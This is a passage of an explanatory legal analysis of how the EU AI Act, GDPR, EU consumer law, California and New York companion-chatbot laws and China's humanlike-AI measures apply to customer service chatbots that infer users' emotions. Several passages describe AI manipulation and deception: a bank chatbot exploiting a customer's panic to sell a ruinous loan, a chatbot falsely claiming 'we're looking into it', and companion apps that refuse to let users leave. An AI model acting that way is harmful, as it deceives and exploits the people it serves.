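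The Commission justifies its caution partly by the weak science behind emotion recognition, since people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. The same is true of text. For example, tweets in African American Vernacular English have been falsely labeled as angry. A better argument for treating text differently is that reading it is less intrusive, though no more accurate, because people choose their words for a reader but can't easily disguise their voice or typing rhythm.

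### What the AI Act requires after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the duties to tell customers when a chatbot or emotion recognition is in use. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists both disclosure duties among the rules that took effect on 2 August.

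| Rule | Chatbot that infers emotion from words | Chatbot that infers emotion from keystrokes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI, Article 50(1) | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that emotion recognition is running, Article 50(3) | No | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | No | Yes | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |

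The manipulation ban applies however a company learns the customer's mood, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour or aim to do so. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Selling unnecessary travel insurance to an anxious customer would seldom cause enough harm. A bank's chatbot that used a customer's panic after a fraud to sell them a ruinous loan would come much closer to breaching the ban.

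Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm. It doesn't list passing moods, but the loan might still break this rule if the bank exploited the customer's poverty rather than just their panic.

The disclosure duty is much easier to apply to a service chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list chatbots for customer support and complaints among the systems the duty covers. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the chatbot, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own chatbot is therefore a provider, while one that uses a software company's product unchanged can usually rely on that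 company to include the notice.

A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough to tell people they are dealing with AI, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". An exception applies where this is obvious, but the Commission limits it to situations with almost no doubt and gives helpdesk chatbots as an example that doesn't qualify. A chatbot with a name and a face, like "Jamie" in *Blame the Bot*, would need a clear statement that it is AI.

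One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling and long conversations in which people may express distress. The chatbot must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused. The refund customer's question, "Does anyone there actually read these?", could reasonably count as asking.

Companies don't have to give this notice when staff properly review the AI's messages and send the messages themselves. They still have to give it when staff are merely able to step in. A system like Taobao's, in which a worker supervises while the AI writes to the customer, would therefore need a notice in the EU.

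A company that infers emotion only from words can meet its duty under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act by telling customers "You're chatting with an AI system." It does not have to add that software is scoring their mood unless data protection or consumer law requires it.

### How the GDPR treats an emotion label

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about someone can be their personal data. An anger label stored with a customer's account is therefore personal data, whether or not the customer was angry. Assigning the label automatically is also profiling, the GDPR's term for using software to evaluate aspects of a person.

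A company needs a legal basis for labeling a customer's emotions. It would often rely on its legitimate interests, such as finding urgent complaints, and must weigh these against the customer's rights. It must also explain why it uses the data. Customers can ask for a copy of their data, which could include the labels, and can challenge inaccurate data. They can also object to the processing, and the company must then stop using their mood for direct marketing.

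The GDPR protects some kinds of data more strictly, including data about health. A label for ordinary anger about a refund doesn't get this extra protection, but a label that indicates depression could. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if it can identify someone uniquely, while the AI Act has no such requirement, as the European Commission points out in a footnote. A program that infers emotion from keystroke timing could therefore be an emotion recognition system under the AI Act even if the timing data doesn't get the GDPR's special protection for biometric data.

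The nearest precedent concerns voice rather than text. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 at the time) for using AI to analyse recorded customer service calls. The software looked for keywords and signs of emotion in callers' speech, and the bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority found that the bank had not properly informed customers, adequately weighed its interests against theirs, or given them an effective way to object.

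All three failings could occur just as easily in a text chat. A company that tells customers it stores chats "for quality purposes" but ranks them by anger would be taking a similar risk. The decision is only a guide, because it comes from one national regulator, and a regulator might consider text analysis less intrusive than voice analysis. If the bank ran the same system today, it would also have to comply with the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

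### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law may help customers when the harm is too small for the AI Act's manipulation ban to apply. The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading conduct by businesses, still applies to chatbots. The directive could cover a chatbot that writes "we're looking into it" when nobody is.

The directive also bans aggressive selling. One factor is whether a business knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. An emotion label could help prove that the business knew, for example if a bank's records show that its software labelled a customer as frightened just before the bank offered them a loan. A mild worry about a flight probably wouldn't be serious enough.

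The planned Digital Fairness Act may make these rules more specific. The Commission held a public consultation on it from July to October 2025, covering manipulative interface design, addictive design, unfair personalisation and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under the act yet.

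### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), regulates companion chatbots but not most service chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid it just by calling its product an assistant.

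The law excludes bots "used only for customer service" or only for purposes such as a business's operations or technical assistance. It doesn't define customer service, but the exclusion would almost certainly cover AliMe's apology for a late parcel, because the whole exchange is about an order.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot remembers that a customer's mother was ill, asks how she is the next time the customer writes, and then chats about the customer's day. The chatbot can sustain a relationship and probably meets the definition. The remaining question is whether the retailer still uses it "only" for customer service.

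The retailer could argue that friendly conversation is part of good service, just as it is in a shop. It could also point to the law's exclusion for video game bots, which applies only if the bot discusses nothing but the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. The customer service exclusion has no such limit on topics, which suggests that some small talk doesn't disqualify a bot.

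A customer could answer that the word "only" sets the limit, and that a conversation about their day has nothing to do with an order. This argument gets stronger the more often people use the chatbot for company. If thousands of customers open it every evening with no purchase or problem to discuss, the retailer will struggle to call it a customer service bot. Occasional small talk during a refund chat is probably safe.

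If the exclusion didn't apply, the retailer would have to tell users that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It would also need a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and would have to remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, it would have to report each year on its crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The retailer would have to notice when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require it to detect emotions more generally.

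New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, has a narrower definition than California's in one respect. The system must ask unprompted emotional questions, as well as remember earlier interactions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that remembers customers but talks about their lives only when they raise the subject might therefore be a companion in California but not in New York. The retailer's chatbot asks about the customer's mother unprompted, so it could meet both definitions.

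New York's law also excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, which raises much the same problem as the word "only" in California's law. Its definition of emotion recognition expressly includes sentiment analysis of text, unlike the EU's. But a chatbot that uses sentiment analysis doesn't count as a companion unless it also simulates a lasting relationship. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

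Other state laws apply to ordinary service chatbots. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers that they aren't dealing with a human if a chatbot could mislead them about this. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to encourage a sale. Neither law requires companies to disclose that they infer emotion.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

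China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and engage in "emotional interaction" (贾 and 龙, 2026, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this definition could cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. AliMe's comforting replies could arguably have counted as such interaction.

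The final measures, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, narrowed this to sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants, but only if these don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service among the excluded services, and the condition appears in the full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

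A chatbot that apologises once for a late refund should therefore be exempt. The retailer's chatbot that remembers a customer's sick mother and asks about her would be much more likely to fall under the measures, even if customers also use it for refunds. Descriptions of the rules in China don't always make this distinction clear. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), for example, lists customer service as a use of humanlike AI services. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions still need work.

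Article 13 requires covered providers to identify safety risks to users promptly. If a provider discovers extreme emotional swings in a user, its chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A customer who has just lost their savings to a scam could trigger this duty.

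The duty to detect dependence is less direct. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and Article 18 requires a provider that discovers signs of dependence to remind users prominently that the replies come from AI. The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text dropped this requirement, but providers would find it hard to comply without some way of detecting distress and heavy use. The final text doesn't set a minimum accuracy for that detection or require a label for every message.

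The measures also restrict what providers can do with the emotions they detect. Article 8 bans manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and flattering them so much that they become emotionally dependent. Under Article 19, a chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave and can't prolong the conversation to keep them. The companion apps that answered a farewell with "No, you're not going" would probably break this rule.

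California and New York mostly require notices and a response to suicide risk. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares their laws with China's draft. It describes the American approach as leaving the relationship to the user's choice, and the Chinese approach as treating users as vulnerable and trying to shape the product itself. The drawback for a company is that it may have to monitor users' emotions more closely to protect them.

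Fines under the Chinese measures are small. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and go up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would cost a business of Alibaba's size far more.
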